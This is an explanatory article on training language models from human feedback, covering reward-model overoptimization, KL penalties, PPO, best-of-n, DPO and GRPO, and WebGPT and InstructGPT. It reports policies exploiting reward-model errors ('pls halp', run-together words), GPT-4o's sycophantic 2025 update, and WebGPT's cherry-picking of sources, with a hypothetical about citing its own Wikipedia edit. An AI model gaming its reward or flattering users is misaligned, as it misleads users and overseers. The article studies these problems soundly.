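The most heavily optimized policy whose summaries the paper prints had reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats. Its summary of a post by a Reddit user in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" In most of its other summaries, too, somebody "stubbornly" does something, this is "negatively effecting" some part of life, and the summary ends with "pls halp".

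These summaries still give a rough idea of the post, unlike the gibberish of 2019. The reward model had learned from people who compared summaries of particular posts, so a summary about the wrong subject would have scored badly. The reward model probably overvalued the additions. For example, "Pls halp" looks like an exaggerated form of "What should I do?", the ending that the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model also overvalued.

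The curve comes from an earlier reward model, trained on less data than the final ones, so it doesn't show exactly how close the final policies were to the point where quality starts to fall.

Drift in nats is also an imperfect measure of the risk of overoptimization. When the team compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling at the same average reward, labelers found the summaries about equally good, even though the policies trained with reinforcement learning were further from the reference model. Some drift therefore changes the text without making it better or worse, and an amount that is safe for one method may not be safe for another.

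### Measuring the problem with a second reward model

Asking people to judge every policy is slow and expensive. A cheaper check is to train two reward models on separate sets of comparisons, optimize the policy against one, and score the results with the other. If only the first model's scores keep rising, the policy is exploiting errors that the second doesn't share.

Nakano and colleagues used a second model like this for WebGPT. It predicted people's preferences well when the system picked the best of up to 64 answers, but they didn't rely on it for policies trained with reinforcement learning. They also expected it to overestimate how much people would prefer the chosen answer if the system picked from many more.

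Anthropic applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half and optimized policies against one of the two models. Both models' scores rose together at first, but later the scores from the model not used for optimization fell behind. Larger preference models were more robust than smaller ones. But the test can miss errors because both models learned from the same group of workers. If those workers preferred responses with broken web links, both models would probably score such responses highly, and their scores would not diverge.

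Bai and colleagues also noticed that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain in reward took about four times the KL divergence. They explained that a small change to the policy affects the average reward in proportion to the size of the change, but affects the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size.

The formula for the best policy gives the same rule. If the reference model's scores for an input follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the best policy improves the average score by exactly

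s × √(2 × KL).

Two nats of drift therefore raise the reward model's score by two standard deviations, and eight nats raise it by four. But people's opinion of the text may be rising more slowly than the score, or falling.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured that difference in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They needed far more judgements than people could supply, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of the labelers. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimized policies against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

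With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score after reinforcement learning closely followed the curve

d × (a − b log d),

where a and b depend on the reward model. The score rises at first, peaks when log d = a/b − 1, and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave a higher peak. The same shape had appeared in the 2020 experiment, but now researchers could predict how it would change with the size of the reward model.

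The three researchers found that, at a given amount of drift, a KL penalty raised the score policies reached from the smaller reward model but did not measurably raise their gold score. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings, and their gold model itself only approximated people's preferences.

This is consistent with the poor ratings for InstructGPT without a penalty. Ouyang and colleagues trained every policy for the same number of episodes, so a policy with no penalty could easily be trained past its peak. A developer who knew where the peak was could stop there. In practice, finding it requires people to judge the outputs, and the penalty gives some protection when nobody has checked recently.

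### The bug that left the text fluent

The 2019 run in which GPT-2 wrote only sexually explicit text shows that the KL penalty protects the quality of the language, whatever content is rewarded. A bug had reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues explained that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty.

At first sight, two reversed signs should make things worse, because a negative penalty would pay the policy to abandon English. The most natural explanation is that the code reversed the whole modified reward, penalty included, and then reversed the penalty a second time. The two changes to the penalty cancelled out, and the policy trained on

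−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

The best policy for this reversed reward is proportional to ρ(y|x) exp(−r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model writes something offensive 10% of the time, and the reward model scores it one point below everything else. At β = 0.1, this policy would write it 99.96% of the time, in fluent English.

A policy trained without any penalty soon writes nonsense that anyone can spot, but with the penalty, a mistake in the reward can produce fluent text that seems to come from a working system. In this case, the bug was obvious from the content as soon as somebody looked. A subtler mistake could take much longer to find.

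### Flattery in GPT-4o

OpenAI had a problem of this subtler kind on April 25, 2025, when it released an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked useful when tested alone. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

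The model did well on OpenAI's automatic evaluations, which did not detect its sycophancy, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The company later called this the wrong decision and said that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

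The episode has more in common with the 2019 summarizer that copied whole sentences than with the gibberish or "pls halp". The gibberish came from a reward model that mispredicted what people would choose. But the labelers in 2019 did choose copied sentences, and some ChatGPT users did give flattery a thumbs-up, so a reward model that predicted those choices perfectly would still have rewarded copying and flattery. A KL penalty can slow a policy's movement towards flattery, but it can't single out flattery from real improvements, since both are ordinary fluent English.

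### The penalty in recent training recipes

Much of the reinforcement learning in recent recipes has no learned reward model to exploit. When a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct, the reward is as reliable for unfamiliar text as for familiar text, so there is less reason to keep the model close to a reference model. A KL penalty also discourages the long chains of working that developers want from a reasoning model, because its starting model would rarely produce them.

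*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty for this reason. The Allen Institute for AI kept it in Tulu 3 in 2024, even for tasks whose answers a program could check, but dropped it a year later for its Olmo 3 models. The institute reported that training without it was stable and didn't lead to overoptimization.

Other developers changed the penalty instead of removing it. DeepSeek kept a small one when it trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, but replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The policy could then move far from where it started, as long as it stayed fairly close to each new reference model. Moonshot penalized Kimi K2 for drifting from the version of the policy that had written the current batch of answers. That penalty is closer to PPO's built-in limit on policy changes than to the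 2019 penalty, which used a fixed reference model.

Learned reward models still need some protection against overoptimization. In the last stage of R1's training, DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that the model could learn to exploit these rewards with longer training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that such early stopping works about as well as the KL penalty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish few such details about their newest models, so it isn't publicly known how many of them still train with a KL penalty.

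## Optimizing the policy: PPO and its alternatives

The optimizer uses the reward model's scores and the KL penalty to change the policy so that it writes high-scoring outputs more often. OpenAI used PPO for this in both papers and again for InstructGPT, and Anthropic used it to train its assistant. However, WebGPT's best version used no reinforcement learning, and DeepMind trained Sparrow with an algorithm older than PPO.

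### One PPO update

At the start of an update, the policy generates a batch of several hundred outputs, and the training program records the probability the policy gave to each token in them. The reward model's score for each finished output then counts as a reward for the last token, in addition to the KL penalty at every token.

A single score for a 48-token summary doesn't show which tokens made the summary good or bad. The value function helps by predicting, before each token, the total reward still to come. Let R_t be the reward at token t and V_t the prediction just before it. The surprise at token t is

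δ_t = R_t + V_{t+1} − V_t,

where the prediction after the last token is zero. A positive surprise means that the output looks more promising with token t than it did before. The advantage of a token is its own surprise plus the later ones, with weights that shrink at each step:

Â_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95. (The general formula also discounts rewards that arrive later, but both OpenAI papers switched this off.)

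Suppose a three-token output scores 1.0, and the value function predicts 0.5 before the first token, 0.2 before the second and 0.9 before the third. Leaving out the KL penalty, the surprises are −0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, and the advantages are 0.46, 0.80 and 0.10. The second token gets the most credit because the prediction rose most after it. The first token gets some credit even though the prediction fell after it, because the output turned out well. In a 48-token summary, a surprise at the last token adds only 9% of its size to the first token's advantage, so the advantages of early tokens depend heavily on the value function's predictions.

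The program now adjusts the policy to increase the average, over all the tokens in the batch, of

min(w_t Â_t, clip(w_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t),

where

w_t = π_θ(y_t|x, y₁…y_{t−1}) / π_old(y_t|x, y₁…y_{t−1}).

Here x is the input, y_t is the token at position t, and θ denotes the policy's parameters. π_θ is the token's probability under the current policy, and π_old is its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. The ratio w_t therefore starts at 1. With the usual ε of 0.2, the clip function raises ratios below 0.8 to 0.8 and lowers ratios above 1.2 to 1.2. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped products.

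A token's probability might have been 0.10 when the policy generated it, and 0.13 or 0.07 after earlier steps on the same batch.

| Probability now | Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Smaller of the two | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.3 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push |
| 0.13 | 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Pushes it down |
| 0.07 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Pushes it up |
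| 0.07 | 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push |

In the first row, the token was a good choice and is already 30% more probable than before. The clipped product stays at 2.4 if the probability rises further, so raising it doesn't increase the objective. In the second row, the probability of a bad choice has gone up by mistake. The unclipped product is smaller here, so the objective uses it and the mistake is corrected at full strength. Schulman and colleagues designed the objective to ignore a large change in probability only when the change would look like an improvement.

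Clipping has no effect on the first pass through a batch, because every ratio is still 1. It matters on later passes, which allow more training on outputs that took a lot of computation to generate. A clipped token's ratio can still move more than 20% from 1, because all the tokens depend on the same parameters and updates for other tokens change it too.

Meanwhile, the program trains the value function to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. After the last pass, it discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one.

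### Settings and the separate value network

| | 2019 paper | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs written during training | 2 million | 1 million |
| Outputs per batch | 1,024 for style, 512 for summaries | 512 for the 1.3-billion model, 256 for the 6.7-billion model |
| Passes per batch | 4 | 4 |
| Learning rate at the start | 0.000014 for style, 0.000007 for summaries | 0.000015 for the 1.3-billion model, 0.000007 for the 6.7-billion model |
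| Value function | Shares a network with the policy | Separate network, started from the reward model |

The 2020 runs used half as many outputs as the 2019 summarizer. The larger 2020 model's batches were also half the size, so it went through about 3,900 batches, the same as the summarizer.

The main change to the optimizer was to give the value function its own network. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues had the policy and the value function share one network, which saves memory. But at the start of training the value function has not yet learned to predict rewards, so its errors are large, and correcting them changes parameters the policy needs to generate text. Stiennon and colleagues found that this could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training, so they separated the two.

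A separate value network can also start from a copy of the reward model. This is sensible because the reward model already estimates the score of a complete summary, and the value network has to estimate that score from an incomplete one.

In the 2020 paper's test of this change, separate networks clearly reached a higher reward than a shared one. The test measured only the reward, not people's opinions of the summaries. The paper also doesn't report how much of the gain came from separating the networks rather than from starting with the reward model.

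The new design needs a lot of memory. The policy, reference model, reward model and value function were all the same size, so training the larger summarizer involved four networks with a total of almost 27 billion parameters. InstructGPT also used a separate value function initialized from the reward model.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling needs none of this, because it only selects among an unchanged model's outputs. Only the order of the scores matters, so there is no need to fix their scale or balance them against a penalty.

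The selected outputs still follow a different distribution from the model's ordinary ones, and a simple formula gives the KL divergence between the two:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking each output by u, the share of the model's outputs that score lower. An output wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n draws could win, so selection makes an output n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. This assumes that no two outputs have the same score. If a model always wrote the same summary, choosing among 64 copies would change nothing, and the true divergence would be zero.

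| n | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 5.2 |
| 2,048 | 6.6 |

The divergence of best-of-n from the reference model grows slowly because each doubling of n adds at most 0.7 nats. The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy of 2020 was 14 nats from its reference model, and best-of-n would need to sample more than three million summaries of each post to reach the same divergence.

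Best-of-n sampling achieves a large gain in reward for a small divergence from the reference model. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 outputs is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, while the best possible policy at the same divergence, 3.2 nats, would gain about 2.5. This fits the 2020 paper's finding that PPO had to move further from the reference model than best-of-n to reach the same reward.

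### Why WebGPT's best system used no reinforcement learning

Nakano and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n on WebGPT, using the same reward model for both. Their baseline was a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate people's browsing and answers. Labelers preferred the best of 64 answers from this model to a single answer 68% of the time, and the PPO model's answers to the baseline's 58% of the time. If these preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula, best-of-64 would beat PPO about 61% of the time in a direct comparison.

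The researchers suggested several reasons for the difference:

- Best-of-64 does far more computing for each question, and having many attempts may help in itself.
- The web is unpredictable. With 64 attempts, the system can visit many more sites and judge afterwards which ones were useful.
- Most of the reward model's training data came from imitation models and best-of-n, so it may have been harder for best-of-n to exploit than for PPO.
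- PPO has many settings to tune, and best-of-n has almost none.

Choosing among 64 answers from the PPO model worked little better than choosing among 64 from the imitation model. PPO and this selection step both optimize for the same reward model, so combining them may mostly exploit its errors further. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's outputs less varied, which leaves fewer distinct answers to choose from.

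After each full attempt, the researchers had the policy write 15 more answers from the same references, which roughly halved the number of attempts PPO needed. They did this because writing the answer took far fewer steps than browsing but accounted for slightly more of the variation in reward. They also carefully tuned the imitation baseline's training length and sampling temperature, which closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and PPO. With a less carefully tuned baseline, reinforcement learning would have looked more useful than it was.

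The 68% and 58% results required different amounts of computation per answer. Best-of-64 runs the whole search 64 times for every question, while PPO needs extra computation only during training. Nakano and colleagues found some benefit from PPO when less computation was available per answer, but left it out of their main evaluations for simplicity. They also scaled n to the model, with 4 answers for the 760-million-parameter version, 16 for the 13-billion-parameter version and 64 for the largest, because a smaller model with many attempts can use as much computation as a larger model with few. For a product that answers millions of requests, a small improvement that adds no computation per answer may be worth more than a larger one that multiplies it by 64.

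### The optimizers behind the assistants

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT with PPO, and their preferred version mixed in updates on pretraining text. Bai and colleagues also used PPO to train Anthropic's assistant.

DeepMind trained Sparrow with advantage actor-critic (A2C) instead of PPO. Glaese and colleagues describe A2C as equivalent to REINFORCE with a baseline, a much older method. Like PPO, A2C raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers that of tokens with negative ones. But it makes only one update per batch, so it doesn't need PPO's ratio or clipping. That update is essentially the same as the first of PPO's four passes.

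When Schulman and colleagues introduced PPO, they compared three algorithms on 49 Atari games, and A2C came first in only one game, whether they scored the speed of learning or the final performance. Those networks were trained from scratch, however, while Sparrow started from a model that could already hold a conversation. DeepMind also tried V-MPO, a more elaborate algorithm of its own, and found that it required more computation without performing significantly better. Sparrow's results therefore suggest that the gains from human feedback don't depend on PPO in particular, although the paper doesn't compare A2C with PPO directly.

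Glaese and colleagues also put the KL penalty in the training loss, with a weight of 0.2, instead of subtracting it from the reward. They went back to sharing parameters between the policy and the value function, because several separate 70-billion-parameter networks would not have fitted in memory. They froze the first 64 of the model's 80 layers and shared them among the policy, the reference model and three reward models. The value function was a small network attached to the policy's last layer. Freezing most of the network may have limited the damage OpenAI had seen from a shared value function, since errors in the value function could change only the top 16 layers.

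Unlike WebGPT, Sparrow did best with reinforcement learning and best-of-n together. The system wrote eight replies, four with search results and four without, and showed the user the one with the highest combined score. The combination may have done best because choosing among the eight replies also determined whether to use search results. The policy had never learned when searching was worthwhile, since the program decided at random during reinforcement learning whether Sparrow would search.

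### What it took to reproduce the 2020 results

When Huang and colleagues repeated the summarization experiment, they listed more than 20 details that mattered or might matter, many of which they found in OpenAI's code but not in its papers. Several concern the special token that marks the end of a text.

The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at this end token (its output at earlier positions is almost always negative), so a summary without one has no valid score. The training program therefore always samples a fixed number of tokens, cuts the text at the first end token, and gives a score of −1 if there isn't one. This also teaches the policy to finish within the limit.

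Programmers of other code often break this arrangement by reusing the end token as padding, which fills short texts up to a standard length. Training ignores padding tokens, so it also ignores the real end token, and the model doesn't learn to stop.

Dropout, which many networks use in training, can also distort PPO's ratio. It switches off random parts of the network at each step, so the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. As a result, the ratios are not 1 on the first pass and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off, as the 2019 team had.

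They rescaled the advantages in each batch to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, following the 2019 code. That code could also rescale the rewards, which the team tested separately. Rescaling the rewards produced shorter summaries that won less often, but summaries of the same length were about as good with or without it.

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's results successfully, though they guessed some details. They assumed that reinforcement learning had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised training, which meant going through each about 8.6 times. According to the appendix of the 2020 paper, reinforcement learning didn't need good reference summaries, so OpenAI used a larger set of roughly 270,000 posts, and each came up fewer than four times.

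Ordinary monitoring would not have caught the smallest model's two failed runs, because they reached a higher reward than the successful runs, even after the KL penalty. They drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model, and their summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". The small reward model probably caused the failures, since it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is below chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger reward models.

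The team also compared the trained models' summaries with the pretrained model's predictions at each token. Most tokens were the ones the pretrained model predicted as most likely, and the differences were mainly at the beginning and end of the summaries. This suggests that much of the ability to summarize came from pretraining, and that PPO adjusted how the model used it.

### Removing the reward model

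PPO needs three or four large networks in memory and has to keep generating text throughout training. In 2023, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which avoids most of this.

DPO starts from the rearranged formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which the reward equals β log [π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same input. Z(x) is the same for both outputs, so it cancels. The policy can therefore take the reward model's place in the 2020 loss:

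loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / ρ(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / ρ(y_l|x)]).

Training raises the probability of the chosen output, y_w, relative to the rejected one, y_l, with both probabilities measured against those of the reference model, ρ. It needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of comparisons, with no separate reward model, value function or sampling.

The two methods would lead to the same policy if training were perfect and the comparisons unlimited, but in practice they differ. Huang and colleagues trained DPO models on the 2020 comparisons and used the formula above to compute a reward from each policy. These rewards predicted people's choices less accurately than ordinary reward models did, at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds.

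One explanation they offer is that DPO's task is harder. An ordinary reward model can widen the gap between two scores by adjusting its last layer. With β = 0.05, a DPO policy has to shift the relative log probability of two summaries by 20 nats to create a reward gap of one point, which means changing the probabilities of many tokens. The loss also depends only on the difference between the two summaries' rewards. In these runs, the rewards for chosen and rejected summaries both generally fell, so the policy often made even the preferred summaries less likely than the reference model did.

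Basic DPO also uses no comparisons of the new policy's outputs, a weakness it shares with the offline runs of 2019. Developers can collect new comparisons and retrain, but that brings back some of the work DPO was meant to avoid.

### Removing the value network

DeepSeek took out a different part. In 2024 it introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the sampling and PPO's clipped ratio but has no value function. The policy writes a group of outputs for each input, and the average reward of the group replaces the value function's prediction:

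Â_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

R_i is the reward for output i, and every token in that output gets the same advantage. If two of four answers to a mathematics problem are correct and score 1 while the others score 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each token gets an advantage of 1 in the correct answers and −1 in the wrong ones.

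GRPO does not need a value network, which is often as large as the policy and is hard to train because it has to predict a reward that arrives only at the end. But the policy has to generate several outputs for every input, and GRPO does not distinguish good steps from bad ones within the same answer. If all the answers in a group score the same, the policy learns nothing from that group.

GRPO suited the reasoning models that followed, because a program can score many answers to a mathematics problem with little computation. DeepSeek used it for R1. DAPO modified it by skipping groups in which the answers were all right or all wrong and by raising the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28%. The old limit had restricted rare tokens the most, since a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 before clipping, while a token at 0.9 could never reach its limit. Moonshot's Kimi K2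 used a different objective but also compared each answer with its group's average score.

Developers often combine these methods. For Tulu 3, the Allen Institute for AI used DPO on comparisons and then PPO on tasks with checkable answers. A year later, it used DPO again for Olmo 3 but replaced PPO with a version of GRPO.

Researchers were still revising PPO's clipping in 2026. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) treats clipping as a way to approximate a strict limit on each update with little computation, and proposes a method that doesn't use it. It isn't publicly known how much of the PPO used in 2019 is still used to train the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

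## What WebGPT and InstructGPT added

OpenAI kept the 2020 training loop for WebGPT and InstructGPT but extended it beyond summarization. WebGPT had to answer questions that its labelers often couldn't answer themselves, and InstructGPT had to respond to whatever OpenAI's customers typed.

### A browser for a language model

Nakano and colleagues took nearly all of WebGPT's questions from ELI5, a dataset from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A good answer to one of these questions usually takes a paragraph or more. Earlier researchers had trained their own systems to find relevant documents, but OpenAI used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and trained GPT-3 to use it much as a person would. About six months before WebGPT, Facebook's researchers had published a paper on giving a language model a search engine.

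GPT-3 can only read and write text, so the team built a text-only browser. At each step, a program gives the model a summary containing the question, the actions taken so far and part of the current page. The model writes one command, the program carries it out, and the model gets a new summary, which is its only memory of the earlier steps.

| Command | What the browser does |
|---|---|
| Search | Sends a query to Bing and shows the results |
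| Click on a link | Opens the linked page |
| Find in page | Jumps to the next place where some text appears |
| Quote | Saves a passage from the current page |
| Scroll up or down | Moves one, two or three steps |
| Top, or back | Returns to the top of the page, or to the previous page |
| End, with an answer | Stops browsing and moves on to writing |
| End, as nonsense or controversial | Stops without answering |

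Any text that isn't a command counts as a wasted action. The quote command works only if the passage appears on the page, so the model can't make up a quotation. The program saves each quoted passage with the page's title and the name of the website.

Browsing stops when the model gives an end command, or when it reaches a limit on the number of actions (100 in the evaluations) or on the total length of its quotations. If the model has saved at least one quotation, the program gives it the question and the quotations, and the model writes an answer that cites them by number. The researchers removed links to Reddit and Quora to keep the model from copying other people's answers.

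A pretrained model hasn't learned these commands, so WebGPT's training had to start with demonstrations. Contractors answered questions using a graphical version of the browser, which recorded each action as a command for GPT-3 to imitate. The team collected about 6,000 demonstrations, which took 15 minutes each on average, in addition to the roughly 21,500 comparisons.

### Judging an answer by its sources

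Nakano and colleagues expected labelers to give more accurate feedback when they judged whether sources supported a claim instead of whether the claim was true, because claims can be too technical or vague for a labeler to check. It is also easier to write clear instructions for judging support, so labelers should agree more often and the reward model should need fewer comparisons. Users also benefit because they can follow the sources themselves.

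A quotation can support a claim without fairly representing the evidence. The labeling instructions ranked unsupported claims first among an answer's faults, ahead of failing to answer the question. An answer on a disputed subject could therefore score well by quoting only the side that labelers would find convincing. Nakano and colleagues worried that their method rewarded this cherry-picking, and that the problem would get worse with more capable models and more subjective questions. They suggested debate as one remedy, in which models learn to find evidence both for and against a claim.

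WebGPT readily accepted a question's assumptions, which the researchers saw as an early sign of the problem. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, it found an unreliable source and answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". In a small test, the researchers asked about 20 conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, phrasing each question in a sceptical, a neutral and a believing way. A neutral question might be what chemtrails are, and a believing one why the government sprays them. The believing questions seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the sample was too small to be sure. The models still rejected the false beliefs more often than they endorsed them.

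Labelers also can't tell from checking sources what an answer leaves out. The team asked one version of WebGPT 64 times what a wedding looks like. Twenty answers contained "America" or "American", and only four focused on another named culture. A labeler could find good support for every sentence about an American wedding without noticing that the question didn't mention America.

Nakano and colleagues pointed out that if WebGPT could fill in forms, it might edit Wikipedia and then quote its own edit as evidence, and that reinforcement learning would probably reward this if it ever happened by chance. They considered the risk very low for WebGPT because its browser could only send searches and follow existing links. They were more concerned that people might trust an answer too much because its citations made it look authoritative.

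### How good WebGPT's answers were

The best system was the 175-billion-parameter model that picked the best of 64 answers, without reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. A model that only imitates its demonstrators should win at most about half the time, so Nakano and colleagues took this as evidence that the comparisons were essential. They added that imitation alone might still pass 50% if the model made fewer careless mistakes than people do.

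Labelers also preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For this test, the researchers removed the citations and hired new labelers, giving them only brief instructions in case ordinary readers didn't share the detailed criteria used in training. The best earlier system won only 23% of the time against the same Reddit answers, though it used much less computation.

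The researchers thought the 56% preference over the demonstrators' answers meant more than the 69% preference over the forum's. Many questions on the forum get only a few hasty answers, and labelers have trouble spotting false claims without citations. The demonstrators used the same browser as the model and followed nearly the same criteria that the labelers used to judge the answers.

Nakano and colleagues also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw false answers from people who believe common myths. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when prompted to be careful, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer and was still truthful more often. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3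 with an ordinary prompt answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT answered that you might cut yourself. WebGPT still did worse than people on the test as a whole.

Some of these gains probably came from the browser and not from human preferences. The researchers partly tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3 to answer short trivia questions from TriviaQA, once with WebGPT's answer in its input and once without. WebGPT's answers raised accuracy from 58.7% to 69.5%, even though this version of WebGPT had learned only from demonstrations.

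### From one task to any request

InstructGPT, which had no browser, addressed GPT-3's tendency to continue the text of a request instead of carrying it out, as it often did. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. It might go on to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what would come next on a web page. Ouyang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a labeler defined "serendipity" and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote three more exercises of the same kind, each with a wrong definition.

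This is why a general assistant needs demonstrations before comparisons. A labeler can only choose among the outputs the model produces, and if all of them are more exercises, the labeler can only pick the least bad one. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, since it makes good outputs more common only after the policy has written some. The 2019 style tasks avoided this problem because GPT-2 could already continue a story.

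OpenAI also lacked suitable requests to train on. GPT-3's customers rarely sent plain instructions. They had learned to write prompts that the model could continue, such as a numbered list of baby names with the third line left blank. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had labelers write the first prompts. Some were tasks of any kind, some were instructions with several worked examples, and others were based on the uses that customers had described when they applied for access. Labelers also wrote the answers, and OpenAI trained a first model on them with supervised learning alone.

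OpenAI released that model to customers as a test version in early 2021. People could type ordinary instructions and get useful answers, and their instructions supplied most of the prompts for the later stages. The researchers took customer prompts only from the Playground, a web page for trying out the models, where OpenAI notified customers that it might train on what they typed. They also limited how many prompts came from any one customer, and tested the models on prompts from customers who hadn't contributed to the training data.

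| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| PPO | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The demonstrations were less varied than one might expect from their number, because when a labeler wrote one instruction with several examples, the researchers turned it into several training items. The PPO prompts needed no human answers or rankings.

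In the rankings data, about 46% of customers' prompts asked for a new piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were general questions and 11% asked for ideas. Summarization, the only task in the 2020 paper, made up about 4%. At least 96% of the data was in English.

### Keeping GPT-3's other skills

Ouyang and colleagues call InstructGPT's lower performance on public tests an "alignment tax". They worried that if aligned models were less capable, developers would have a reason to use unaligned ones. The table shows the 175-billion-parameter models' scores on four public tests when the prompt contained no worked examples. Each test has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

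| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reading and arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely ending | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

Mixing in pretraining text, the remedy they chose, changes the full objective to

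E[r(x, y) − β log (π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))] + γ E[log π(z)].

The first part is the familiar reward with its KL penalty, averaged over customers' requests x and the policy's answers y. In the second part, z is a passage from GPT-3's original training data, and log π(z) is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives it. Pretraining raises this same number. The coefficient γ weights the second part, and setting it to zero gives ordinary PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used 27.8.

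For every answer the policy generated, the program also trained it on eight pretraining examples. It computed the two updates separately and added them, which doubled the training time. In tests on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, values of γ of 20 or more removed the losses on SQuAD and DROP. The reward fell somewhat, but labelers' ratings hardly changed.

For the largest model, the remedy worked well on SQuAD and translation but did little for DROP. Most of the decline on DROP had already appeared during supervised training. But when the prompt included a few worked examples, the supervised model scored 35.9 on DROP, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3, and the final model scored 33.3. This suggests that the models could still do the task but were less likely to answer in the expected form without an example.

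Pretraining text is also the source of many of the habits that human feedback is supposed to correct, and Ouyang and colleagues warned that mixing it in could make some of them more likely. This may be why the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, while the other models trained with PPO did better.

### What people preferred

Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. GPT-3 does better when its prompt begins with examples of an assistant following instructions, so two researchers each spent an hour trying out different openings, and the team used the one that led to the answers the reward model scored highest. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 with this opening 71% of the time. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter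 GPT-3, which is more than 100 times as large.

These prompts came from people using an early InstructGPT, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 and got similar results.

InstructGPT also beat the supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. This partly provides the comparison missing from the 2020 paper, because this supervised model learned from answers written by paid labelers. But InstructGPT used both those answers and rankings for another 33,000 prompts, so the result doesn't show which kind of data is more useful for the same money.

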